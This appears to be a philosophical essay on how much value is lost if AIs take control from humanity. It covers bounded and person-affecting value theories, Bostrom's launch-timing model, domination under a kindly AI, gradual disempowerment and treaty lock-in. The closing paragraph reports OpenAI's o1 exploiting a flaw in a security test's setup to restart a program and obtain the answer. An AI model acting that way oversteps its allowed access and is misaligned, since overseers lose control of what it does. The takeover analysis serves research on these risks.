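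Uncertainty about aliens helps the defender. If aliens use the whole unreachable universe well, humans can add less than one part in $10^{25}$ to the universe's value, because the total is already so close to its upper limit. If humans are alone, they can add almost all the value there will ever be. So someone who thinks there is even a 0.1% chance that humans are alone should give that case nearly all the weight when comparing expected values, and in that case the curve is far from straight. The drawback is that this person must plan as if humanity were alone while being 99.9% sure that it isn't, and many people dislike this kind of reasoning in the linear view.

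Views that depend on averages change in a stranger way. If $n$ people with average wellbeing $a$ join a background population of $m$ with average $c$, the overall average changes by

$$\frac{n(a - c)}{m + n}$$

which is nearly proportional to $n$ when $m$ is large. Tarsney and Thomas prove that, as the background grows, average utilitarianism and variable value views come to agree with a view that adds up how far each new life lies above or below $c$. If most of the background consists of small animals with short lives, $c$ is probably close to zero, and more happy people make things better in proportion to their number. If it consists mostly of aliens with marvellous lives, $c$ could be so high that adding merely happy people makes things worse. Humans who gave up their galaxies might then be doing the universe a favor.

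A defender could avoid this by counting only those who live in the part of the future we can affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this abandons the simple aim of making the world a better place and can bring people with the same values into conflict.

In their example, two planners each want the highest average wellbeing among people who live in their own future. The first must create either one person with a wellbeing of 0, who will die before the second planner acts, or one with −1, who will still be alive then. The second must create either three people with 5 or one with 6. If nobody else is alive, the second planner creates the person with 6. If the person with −1 is alive, the second planner creates the three people with 5, because that gives an average of 3.5 instead of 2.5. The first planner foresees this and creates the person with −1, because an average of 3.5 is better than the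 average of 3 from a 0 followed by a 6. Both planners would have preferred a 0 followed by three 5s to this outcome.

### A ceiling on what humans add

One can put the ceiling on the difference that humanity makes, instead of excluding distant lives from a calculation of averages. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. Here, only what happens inside the bubble matters, however many other bubbles there are. The figures in the table of star systems then hold even in a universe crowded with other life, and 1% of the galaxies is nearly as good as all of them.

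Their main objection is that such a view violates stochastic dominance, one of the least demanding rules of rational choice. The rule is to prefer one option to another if the first gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching some level.

The following example with a fair coin comes from *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022), with the numbers changed slightly.

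| Goodness of the world | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 30 |

Both A and B guarantee a world worth at least 10 and give a 50% chance of at least 20, but only B gives any chance of 30, so B stochastically dominates A. Compared with doing nothing, A adds 10 whichever way the coin lands, while B adds either 0 or 30. If we apply the bounded formula to these differences, with $k = 10$, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.375. B would score less than 0.5 even if it could add a billion instead of 30.

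In this example, the same coin flip determines both how good the world would have been anyway and how much each option adds. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, gives a reason to think the conflict is more common. He argues that if people are uncertain enough about the background value of their options, stochastic dominance alone captures most of the plausible implications of maximising expected value. Deep uncertainty about the rest of the universe could be enough. A ceiling on the difference humans make would then often lead people to choose dominated options, since it is meant to make them turn down large gains in expected value. But Tarsney's approach allows people to refuse some extreme gambles on tiny probabilities, so a person might be able to avoid dominated options and still choose the utopia.

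Groups can also defeat their shared aims when each cares about the difference it makes itself. Greaves and colleagues describe two people, Rio and Renzo, who each choose between a safe and a risky way of saving lives. The safe option saves two lives but does a small harm, say one as bad as losing half a life. The risky one saves either four lives or none, and if both people choose it, exactly one of them succeeds. Each dislikes the risk of making no difference, so both play safe, and together they do as much good as saving three lives. If both had taken the risk, they would certainly have saved four. Two human settlements could make the same mistake if each put a ceiling on how much it valued its own contribution.

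A defender can reply that people may reasonably care about humanity's own story as well as about how good the universe is. Greaves and colleagues conclude that such preferences are not purely benevolent, but they do not call them wrong. The reply seems a fair account of what many people want, but it concerns what humans may hope for on their own behalf, not how much value the universe loses.

Another reply is to repair the view. *Better difference-making views* describes a method called statewise sorting, which ignores which state of the world each result occurs in. In the coin example, one sorts each option's results from worst to best and compares them in that order. Doing nothing gives 0 and 10, A gives 10 and 20, and B gives 10 and 30. Compared with doing nothing, A adds 10 and 10, while B adds 10 and 20, so B correctly comes out ahead. The essay also considers measuring options against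 alternatives other than doing nothing. On most views of that kind, the comparison between two options depends on whether a third is available, which many people would find as odd as the original problem.

### Adding up good and bad

So far, the formula has ignored suffering. A future with a ceiling might contain both good and bad things, and Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two ways to combine them. If $g$ is the amount of good and $b$ the amount of bad, separate summing gives

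$$V = f(g) - f(b)$$

while joint summing subtracts first and gives $V = f(g - b)$, at least when there is more good than bad.

Joint and separate summing can rank futures differently even in small cases. Compare a future with ten units of good and one of bad to a future with five units of good and no bad, and let $k = 1$. Joint summing gives the first 0.90 and the second 0.83. Separate summing still gives the second 0.83 but gives the first only 0.41, because the tenth unit of good adds very little while the first unit of bad subtracts a lot.

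In a civilisation that fills the reachable universe, separate summing makes even a tiny share of suffering very important. If the resources of one star system out of $10^{22}$ produce suffering and the rest produce good, the good is worth almost exactly 1 and the suffering subtracts 0.5. If ten systems produce suffering, the total value falls to 0.09. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that such a view is as hard to satisfy as a linear one, though for a different reason.

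Summing goods and bads separately also implies that expansion can make a future much worse. A single star system in which 1% of the resources produce suffering scores about 0.49. If the same civilisation spreads to every galaxy and keeps the same proportions, the good and the bad both get so close to their ceilings that they nearly cancel, and the future is worth almost nothing. Most people who find the common-sense utopia appealing would be surprised that a vast number of copies of it, each with the same small flaw, are only about as good as extinction.

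A defender could accept this and say that preventing suffering matters more than adding happiness. Many people would agree, up to a point. But the defence would then no longer support the comforting conclusion about partial control, because humans could fill their 1% of the galaxies with perfect lives and suffering in a few systems that belong to AIs could still destroy most of the future's value.

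The problem gets worse if suffering has no ceiling, as Moorhouse and MacAskill think plausible, since it seems one can always make a terrible world twice as bad by making it larger. But if suffering does have a ceiling, worlds that are already dreadful raise a different problem. Suppose a million star systems contain only suffering. The score is then within a millionth of its floor, so adding another billion such systems would lower it by less than a millionth. Adding one system of happy people would raise it by 0.5. On separate summing, adding both would therefore be a great improvement.

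Joint summing avoids giving small amounts of suffering too much weight, because a large surplus of good outweighs them. If 1% of all resources produce suffering and the rest produce good, the future still scores almost 1. But joint summing has what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a "scale tipping" problem. If a million galaxies of good exactly balance a million galaxies of bad, the future is worth no more than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star, a change of about one part in $10^{17}$, raises its value to 0.5, and adding ten raises it to 0.91, which is near-best.

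The defender's best reply is that such a close balance would be an extraordinary coincidence. In most futures, one side would outweigh the other by far more than a few star systems, so a change that small wouldn't alter the verdict. Scale tipping is therefore unlikely to mislead anyone in practice, but the reply doesn't explain why ten star systems should matter so much in a universe that already has a million galaxies of happy people and a million of miserable ones.

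Joint summing also needs a way to value futures in which the bad outweighs the good. Suppose that each star system's worth of net suffering subtracts 1, without limit. A universe full of suffering then scores $-10^{22}$, so a one in $10^{22}$ chance of such a universe is enough to cancel a near-certainty of the best future, and any greater chance makes extinction preferable. Moorhouse and MacAskill note one way to avoid this conclusion: aliens might settle our part of the universe if we don't, and might be even more likely to fill it with suffering. A lower limit on the value of bad futures would avoid it more dependably. But people in a world close to that limit could then lose almost no more value, so they should accept an even chance of adding unlimited suffering for an even chance of cancelling the suffering that already exists.

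Some defenders may prefer not to commit to a formula, and say instead that the common-sense utopia and a universe of flourishing galaxies can't be ranked. This view can't be placed on the scale from 0 to 1, and Moorhouse and MacAskill leave its plausibility to further work. Being vague about where the ceiling lies gives defenders less protection. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that one can often represent an incomplete ranking by a set of precise formulas and test each separately. If every formula in the set has a low ceiling on the difference humans make, they all have the problem with stochastic dominance.

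The version that best supports the original intuition sets a low limit on the value humanity can add, combines good and bad before applying that limit, and also limits how bad a future can be. On this version, humans with 1% of the galaxies keep practically all the value, provided that the AIs' galaxies don't contain more suffering than the human ones can outweigh. Its supporters must also accept either dominated choices or a repair with its own oddities, as well as scale tipping and reckless gambles in terrible worlds. Limiting the value of the whole universe instead avoids the conflict with stochastic dominance, but supports the intuition only for people who give real weight to the possibility that humanity is alone. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the surviving views too narrow and too strange to be likely. Their objections are strong, but people who can't believe that the 0.001% gamble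 is better than a guaranteed utopia may reasonably find these implications easier to accept.

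## The case for judging the loss by its effect on people alive now

Even on a bounded view, adding happy people makes the future at least slightly better. People who hold person-affecting views usually deny this, because they judge an outcome only by how particular people fare. On their view, if AIs take every other galaxy and leave it empty, the people who could have lived there lose nothing, because they never exist. How much humanity loses depends on what happens to the people who do exist, nearly all of whom expect to spend their whole lives on Earth.

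### People who never exist

On person-affecting views, as Beckstead describes them, bringing a person into existence can't benefit that person, because if they had never existed, there would have been nobody to go without the benefit. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favor making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. This seems natural in private life, since a couple who decide not to have a child don't owe an apology to the child they might have had.

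Most people also think it would be wrong to create someone whose life would be nothing but agony. But if existing can't be better for someone than never existing, it's hard to see how it can be worse. Johann Frick answers that our reasons to care about possible people are conditional, like our reasons to keep promises. You should keep any promise you make, but you have no reason to make promises just to keep them. Similarly, we should make sure that anyone we create has a good life, but we have no reason to create people just so that they can have good lives. By this reasoning, there is something wrong with a galaxy full of suffering but not with an empty one.

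Neutrality about creating happy people leads to a well-known puzzle. Imagine three worlds that are identical except that one extra person doesn't exist in the first, has a life worth 5 in the second, and has a life worth 10 in the third. If adding a happy person leaves a world exactly as good as before, the second and third worlds are each as good as the first. They must then be as good as each other, although the third is clearly better for her. Defenders can reply that a world with an extra happy person is neither better nor worse than the world without her, nor exactly as good. That avoids the contradiction, but it means that some outcomes can't be ranked, so the view can't be placed on the scale from 0 to 1.

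The non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous, is more serious for a permanent loss of control. Who is born depends on small details, such as when their parents conceive. An AI takeover would disrupt nearly everyone's life, so within a few generations everyone alive would be someone who wouldn't otherwise have been born. Suppose humans then live in a comfortable reserve for a million years. Those born there have lives worth living and wouldn't have existed without the takeover, so it didn't make them worse off. A strict person-affecting view therefore counts only the harm to people alive at the time or already certain to be born, however long the disempowerment lasts.

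Some philosophers accept this conclusion. Others reject it because of cases like Gregory Kavka's, in which a couple accept money to have a child who will be a rich man's slave. The child's life is worth living, and she wouldn't exist without the deal, yet something has gone badly wrong. One explanation is that the owner wrongs her every day he keeps her enslaved, since he could free her. Likewise, if AIs overrule someone born in the reserve 500,000 years from now, that person exists by then, and the AIs could stop. This reply makes the interests of later generations count again, but it gives no reason to fill more galaxies with people.

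### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom discussed person-affecting views in *Astronomical Waste*, after making his argument from the size of the universe. He wrote that if nobody alive at the time would live long enough to benefit from space settlement, extinction would deprive each of the roughly six billion people then living of about 40 years of life. He called this a large disaster, but one of broadly the same order as world poverty, hunger and disease. He added that some of those people might live long enough to benefit, in which case speed would matter as well as safety, because people would die waiting.

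Two decades later, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asked when it would be best to launch superintelligence if only existing people's interests count. He assumes that without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If $x$ is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, then launching now gives people more expected years than never launching if

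$$(1 - x) \times 1{,}400 > 40$$

which is true for any risk below 97%.

This figure depends mostly on the 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence extended life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The limit also falls if people care less about distant years. If each year counts for 3% less than the one before, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, the same comparison gives a limit of about 44%.

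People could also wait while safety research reduces the risk, though some would die before the new medicine arrived. Let $m_0 = 1/40$ be the annual death rate before the launch, $m_1 = 1/1{,}400$ the rate after it, and $r$ the rate at which research reduces the risk. In Bostrom's model without discounting, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

$$P^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

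If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, $P^*$ is about 19%. At that level of risk, another year of research would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but the average person would have a roughly 2% chance of dying during that year. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a best delay of 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50%, and about eight months if it starts at 20%.

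The best time to launch differs from person to person. At the same rate of research, the formula gives 65% for someone with five years left to live and 13% for someone with 60. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off favors speed.

So far, failure has meant that everyone dies. Bostrom notes that people could tolerate an even higher chance of misaligned superintelligence, plausibly up to 100%, because a misaligned AI might not kill everyone. He suggests that $x$ could instead stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an AI takeover, which would kill a fifth of humanity and give everyone else the new medicine. The expected fraction is then 10%, which is below 19%, so the best delay falls from 9.4 years to zero. This calculation gives no weight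 to the survivors' permanent loss of control.

The table shows how the loss rises with the harm, based on Bostrom's two life expectancies. The last column compares each outcome with superintelligence that humans control and that gives everyone the medicine.

| What happens to people alive now | Average years left | Change from a world without superintelligence | Years lost compared with success |
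|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies and everyone gets the medicine | 1,400 | +1,360 | 0% |
| Half die and the rest get the medicine | 700 | +660 | 50% |
| Nobody dies and nobody gets the medicine | 40 | 0 | 97% |
| A quarter die and nobody gets the medicine | 30 | −10 | 98% |
| Everyone dies | 0 | −40 | 100% |

The losses come in degrees, but their size depends heavily on what the outcome is compared with. If AIs take over, leave everyone unharmed and withhold the medicine, people are no worse off than if nobody had built superintelligence, but they still lose 97% of the years they could have had. So a person-affecting view can also imply a near-total loss if it compares what people get with the best they could have had.

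Adding up years in this way can also hide terrible harms. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the other 3% the medicine would raise the average from 40 years to 42. Few people would call this good for humanity. Someone with a person-affecting view doesn't have to either, because they can think that killing people wrongs them in a way that failing to extend other people's lives does not. Bostrom's more elaborate models give less weight to the later years of a very long life, which makes the best launch date somewhat later. He says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

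Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58 he is older than most people alive, so by the formula he stands to gain more than most from an early launch, but he worries that AI might kill him before he turns 65. A person could accept Bostrom's person-affecting premise and still share this worry, because the premise is about whose interests count and doesn't imply anything about how likely disaster is.

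### What people want from a future they won't see

People care about more than how long they live. They want their children to have good lives, and many want to live in a world they can understand. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks how you would react if you knew that you would die at a normal age, but that everyone else would die thirty days later. He thinks most people would be horrified and would lose interest in much of what they now do. Cancer research, for example, would seem pointless if nobody would be around to use the cure. So people alive today have a stake in later generations, even if those generations have no claim to exist.

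Comfortable disempowerment would protect much of the stake that people alive now have in later generations, because those generations would still be born. It would do less for people who want humans to carry on the work they contributed to. A physicist might feel her career had lost some of its point if AIs made every later discovery, while a gardener might not mind. For most people, such losses would be far smaller than the loss of everyone who comes after them.

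Existing people might also want other star systems for themselves if they lived long enough to reach them. But all eight billion could have one each and use less than a tenth of the Milky Way's stars. On a person-affecting view, people would therefore lose little or nothing by keeping only the Milky Way instead of all 20 billion galaxies. They could lose a great deal by living on the "server rack" that Nesov imagines if they would otherwise have had a star each.

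### Influence that most people never had

Some people think that humanity's loss of control would hardly matter to individuals, because nearly everyone already lives without influence over the world. An ordinary worker does a job that someone else would otherwise do, and can lose it in a recession that nobody they know caused or understands. Their vote almost never decides an election. People they will never meet choose which technologies get built, and their children get many beliefs from a culture that no parent can control. Most people are still reasonably happy, because they care more about family, friends and hobbies than about changing history. If strangers already make the big decisions, it isn't obvious why it matters whether they are human.

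The history of the aristocracy seems to support this. Aristocrats lost most of their power after the industrial revolution, but their descendants are still richer than average and have electricity and modern medicine. Few of them would choose to rule an estate if it meant a serious risk of dying of smallpox. Humans who lost power to AIs might likewise find that growing wealth more than made up for it.

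This argument shows that a good life doesn't require influence over the course of history, but people could still lose something if all humans lost their influence, because each person depends on the influence of others. In a town of 10,000 voters, one vote makes almost no difference to the water supply. But if nobody in the town could vote, the council could let the pipes rot, and everyone would have to drink the water. Each resident would lose the protection that came from 10,000 votes together, which is worth far more than a single vote.

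People who never vote also benefit because their rulers need them. Governments depend on citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in armies, which gives even selfish rulers a reason to keep their citizens healthy and reasonably content. AIs that could do all of this themselves would not have that reason.

The argument also implies that if a foreign power conquered a country, abolished its elections and governed it well, the average citizen would have no complaint, having never decided an election anyway. Most people think the citizen would have a complaint. The aristocrats are also a poor comparison, because they lost their privileges but remained citizens with the same vote and legal protection as everyone else, while humans under AI rule might have neither.

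### Living at a kind master's mercy

The conquered citizens would have a complaint even if they were treated well. According to *Digital Domination* (2025), the republican tradition in political philosophy holds that freedom requires more than going through life unimpeded. In this tradition, people are unfree when they are dominated, meaning that they live under someone else's arbitrary power, whether or not that person uses it. A slave whose master never interferes is therefore unfree, though he would count as free under what Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, which requires only that nobody stops people from doing what they choose.

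Philip Pettit, the best-known living defender of this idea, thinks that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the party interfering doesn't have to follow the interests and opinions of the people affected. So a kind master dominates his slaves, because only his own goodwill restrains him, while a law that citizens can challenge and repeal restricts what they do without dominating them.

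In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applies this to the hope that a superintelligence might care about us. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, once said that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that a pet with the run of the house is still a pet. Even if an AI asked people what they wanted and did it, they would be unfree as long as they couldn't stop it from doing something else. They couldn't overthrow a superintelligence the way citizens can ultimately overthrow their government.

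Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which says that free citizens can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. He expects people living under a superintelligence to always try to please it, as dogs and cats try to please their owners. Even a kind AI would have this effect, since nobody could be sure its kindness would last.

*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) explains that the central concern in domination is whether one party's influence over another's choices is legitimate. Who gets the benefits matters less, so generous treatment doesn't answer the objection. An AI that gave every human a star system but kept the power to take it back would still dominate them.

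Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, responds that Sparrow's reasoning would also apply to a perfectly good God, who could interfere in our choices and whom we could neither control nor overthrow. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore also hope that God doesn't exist, but many people who value freedom have no such hope. Luck adds that Pettit wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the kind of state he recommends.

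One could accept the conclusion about God, as some atheists do, or point out that God's goodness is supposed to be necessary, while an AI's friendliness would depend on how people had trained it. This difference makes trusting an AI riskier, but it doesn't help Sparrow's argument, since he thinks that even an AI guaranteed never to want to harm us would dominate us if it could harm us. Luck's comparison is a good reason to think that other benefits can outweigh domination, but a weaker reason to think that people lose nothing by being dominated, because someone can be glad to have a benevolent ruler and still regret having no say.

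### Degrees of self-government

Pettit's phrase "to the extent that" implies that domination comes in degrees. It is worse if the powerful party can interfere more easily, if people have less control over how it does so, or if it can interfere in more of their choices. Humans who had lost all say over other galaxies but made their own laws on Earth, and could defend them, would hardly be dominated. If the AIs could also decide how many children those humans had, the humans would be much more dominated.

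Formal rights also seem to stop helping beyond some threshold. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) notes that independent central banks are compatible with freedom partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate, and occasionally do. When officials have too much power, the usual remedy is to reform the institution. But if AIs dominate people because they are so much more capable, reform may not help, since a right to override them does little for people who can't enforce it. If a treaty gave humans a veto over everything on Earth but the AIs could ignore it without consequence, humans would be almost as dominated as they would be without the veto. The paper also cautions that Pettit's theory wasn't built for such unequal parties and probably needs further work before it can cover them.

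On this view, security matters more than the size of the human share. Humans would be free if they had one planet that no AI could take from them, but not if they had a third of all galaxies and the AIs could take that share back at any time. On a linear view, humans would have kept billions of times as much value in the second case.

A person-affecting view can include freedom among the things that make people's lives go better. Suppose an AI takeover kills nobody and leaves lifespans unchanged, but makes every year of life worth a fraction $f$ less than a free year. Existing people then lose a fraction $f$ of the value of their remaining lives. If $f$ is 0.4, that is as bad for them as a 40% chance of everyone dying immediately. Long lives make the total loss larger, because eight billion people who each live 1,400 years will spend about 11 trillion years under AI rule.

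Counting survivors' loss of freedom changes the earlier result about when to launch. That calculation counted only deaths, so with a 50% chance of a takeover that kills a fifth of humanity, it was best to launch immediately. If $f$ is 0.4, people lose 52% of what they would otherwise have had in a takeover: 20% from the deaths and 32% from the survivors' loss of freedom. The expected loss rises from 10% to 26%, and the best delay rises from zero to about three years, without counting any value from other galaxies.

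However, even a large $f$ rarely makes disempowerment worse than never building superintelligence. If the AIs share the medicine and kill nobody, people get 1,400 years at 60% of the value of a free year. Those are worth 840 free years, compared with the 40 they would otherwise have had. Life under AI rule would have to lose more than 97% of its value for 40 free years to be better. Anyone who would still choose the 40 years must think that no number of comfortable years can make up for living at another's mercy.

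People disagree widely about how large $f$ is. Luck quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as wanting to be "the family pet" and have AI take care of him, which suggests that his $f$ is close to 0. Many others have risked death for their country's independence, though they may also have hoped for better treatment.

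## Whether partial control can last

A third of the galaxies is worth a third of the future only if humans keep it. If they held a third of all resources for the first million years of a trillion-year future and then lost everything, they would have had only about one part in three million of the total, assuming resources are used at a steady rate. Freedom on a single planet also lasts only until someone stronger decides to end it. The loss of value can therefore be partial only if the human share stops shrinking at some intermediate level.

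### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could permanently lose their influence even if no AI ever tried to seize power. They think markets, states and cultures mostly give people what they want because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's work and cooperation. This need protects even people who never try to influence the systems, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

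In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and because the buyer earns wages too. If AIs do the work, most people lose their income, and with it most of their say over what the economy produces. Firms that keep humans in charge of investment and purchasing lose business to firms that don't. People also stop training for jobs they expect AIs to take, which speeds up the change.

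Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, which limits what any ruler can do, but an obedient AI army would remove that limit.

Cultures depend on people because ideas have needed human minds to spread. An ideology that ruins its believers eventually runs out of them, but AIs could keep spreading it without any human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of machines helping to spread a pattern. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on a moody and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became training data for later models. Other companies' models can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

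Using one institution to repair another can make things worse. If AIs take people's jobs, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then rely on the government for income while it no longer needed their taxes, so they would have less influence over it. Companies that profit from replacing workers would also have the money and motive to lobby against restrictions.

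### From a smaller share to none

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of economic power falls, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford basic necessities in a wealthy economy.

To see how the relative form works, suppose humans start with 90% of all wealth and AIs with 10%, and human wealth grows by 5% a year while AI wealth grows by 20%.

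| Years | Human wealth, compared with the start | Human share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90% |
| 20 | 2.7 | 38% |
| 50 | 11 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 132 | 0.001% |

People get steadily richer, and their share never reaches zero. They become poor only if something else goes wrong. For example, Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AIs could outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials. If those prices also rose by 20% a year, all human wealth after 50 years would buy only about 1/800 as much land as at the start. People who already owned enough land and solar panels would be safe from the higher prices, as long as someone still enforced their property rights.

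Kulveit and colleagues say that humans would likely become disempowered if all these institutions drifted away from human interests together, and that extinction could plausibly follow. They say comfortable people could become destitute in several ways, but give little reason to think any of these would happen. They also don't explain why the human share would keep falling instead of settling at, say, 5%.

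They don't need to show this to call the outcome a catastrophe, because they regard even the comfortable version as an enormous loss of human potential. But someone who thinks a moderately good future keeps most of the value, or who cares mainly about people alive now, could accept all their claims about markets and states and still reject that judgement.

One of their own examples suggests that a small share can persist. Many Indigenous peoples in North America produce more elaborate traditional art than before and have stronger ties with one another, thanks partly to modern technology, yet they have little influence within the countries around them. These peoples reached this position only after losing most of their land.

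### Collapse and resistance

Institutions might break down instead of carrying on without people. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a sudden AI catastrophe with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her scenario, set in 2040, AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible, networks of hacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society sometimes partly recovers, but becomes more fragile overall.

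Preventing this kind of collapse would take different measures from preventing gradual disempowerment. More reliable power grids would help prevent the collapse Kasirzadeh describes, but they wouldn't give citizens any influence over a government that no longer needed them. A collapse also wouldn't necessarily leave AIs in control, since it might destroy the factories and power stations they depend on.

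The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts treat people as nearly passive, including feedback that makes the dangers worse but none that limits them. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, as did farm labourers in the 1830s. Screenwriters have used collective bargaining and strikes to demand protection from AI. Many workers now threatened by AI are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, China and the European Union because their laws and institutions differ, which makes a simultaneous worldwide loss of control less likely.

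He uses "social singularity" to mean a sharp break in society that happens because people expect AI to surpass them, possibly before it does. He compares this to a bank run, in which depositors who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. With AI, the fear could instead help prevent the feared outcome, because people who expected to lose control might act in time to keep it.

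The objection is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss regulation, redistribution and stronger democracy. They argue that such measures can backfire or make the countries that adopt them fall behind. But Jedlička is right that they say little about organised conflict, which could change the outcome greatly.

But conflict might not produce a stable division of control. Jedlička accepts that a government could crush a revolt and entrench itself permanently, and that disempowerment could proceed for a long time before anything interrupted it. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. If AIs remove that need, people have to win lasting protections while their resistance still has some force.

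It is hard to measure how much control people have already handed over. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AIs mostly make, and how much AIs spend without supervision. Workers' steady 60% share of income suggests that AI had not replaced much human labour by the time the paper was written, but the share of work that AI does is a poor measure of its control. A spreadsheet does nearly all of an accountant's arithmetic but controls nothing. An AI that chooses which three of 300 job applicants a manager will meet does only part of the hiring work, but it makes most of the decision. Workers' share of income could also fall to zero while people kept full control, if they owned the AIs and the AIs obeyed them.

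### Rules that AIs enforce

AIs could also make a human share last. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to preserve a set of rules for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

States have often changed because their rulers died, their soldiers rebelled or foreigners invaded. AIs don't have to die, and an army of AIs could be loyal to a constitution instead of a ruler. An AI that understood the constitution in detail could apply it to cases its drafters didn't foresee.

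Storing several copies of the rules would protect them from copying errors. If each stored copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. A harder problem is that AIs' goals might change as they learn. An institution could check later versions against the originals. It could also restart an unchanged copy of the original AI for each important decision and ask that copy to judge.

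Finnveden and his co-authors are confident that information can be stored, but less confident that changes in values can be prevented. They also assume that people find out how to give AIs the goals they intend. Their argument is strongest for a single institution with unchallenged military and economic power, which humans with only a partial share of control are unlikely to have. To keep that share, those humans would need either a dominant institution that chose to protect them or an agreement with others who could otherwise take it.

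Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how two countries could make such an agreement permanent. Each would make its military and police AIs loyal to the treaty and check the other's AIs by examining their internal workings. Both might agree to this to avoid a war. A treaty between humans and AIs could work the same way, but humans might not understand the AIs well enough to check them. They would then need other AIs to do it, and if they could build AIs trustworthy enough for that, they would already have solved much of the problem that made them lose control. So such a treaty is most plausible if humans make it while they still have trustworthy AIs and considerable power of their own.

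The protection doesn't have to be perfect at first. Forethought imagines leaders who are secure for ten years, use that time to make themselves secure for the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. If they have a 10% chance of losing power in each period, they have about a 6% chance of lasting a billion years, because that takes only 27 periods. If the risk also halves from each period to the next, their chance of never losing power is about 81%. With a constant 10% risk every decade, they would have less than a 0.003% chance of lasting even a thousand years. Humans who wanted to keep a third of the galaxies would also have to keep reducing the risk of losing them. AIs that had taken everything could use the same methods to stop humans from ever getting any of it back.

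### Distance as protection

Humans might need less trust if their share were far away from everyone else's. Forethought argues that a group holding a star system might be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker. But castles and later trenches also gave defenders the advantage, until attackers found ways to overcome them. Star systems would be permanently safe only if defence still had the advantage once all important technologies had been invented.

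If defence does keep the advantage, the first division of the star systems will largely determine who holds them forever, apart from later trades and gifts. The most powerful groups would get the most if settlers could keep whatever they reached first, while an auction would favour the richest. In the example in the table, humans who bought star systems in proportion to their wealth would get 38% of them after 20 years but only 1.1% after 50, so an early division would be much better for them. Settlement could start early. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy beyond it.

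Distance wouldn't protect humans who kept only the Earth, because AIs elsewhere in the solar system would be close by. It also wouldn't protect humans who had their own star systems if the AIs guarding those systems stopped being loyal.

### A little sunlight

Without a treaty or a defensible territory, humans would depend on the AIs' goodwill. Nesov thinks a little goodwill would be enough, since keeping humans alive takes almost none of a superintelligence's resources. Yudkowsky argues that needing so few resources won't protect humans if the AIs don't care about them at all (*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute).

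The Earth receives about 0.000000045% of the Sun's light. AIs that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of their energy if they left a gap for the Earth. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. He could easily give you $77, but that is no reason to think he will. Similarly, the small size of the loss is no reason to think the AIs would leave a gap.

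Humans also can't rely on having something to sell. By the principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But the stronger country may gain more by taking the weaker one's land than by trading with it. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than the cost of feeding them.

Some people hope that AIs will be easygoing and stop once they have enough. Yudkowsky replies that companies will keep building more ambitious ones, which solve harder problems and earn more money. His example is a security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test setup, started a new copy of the program, and had it print the answer.

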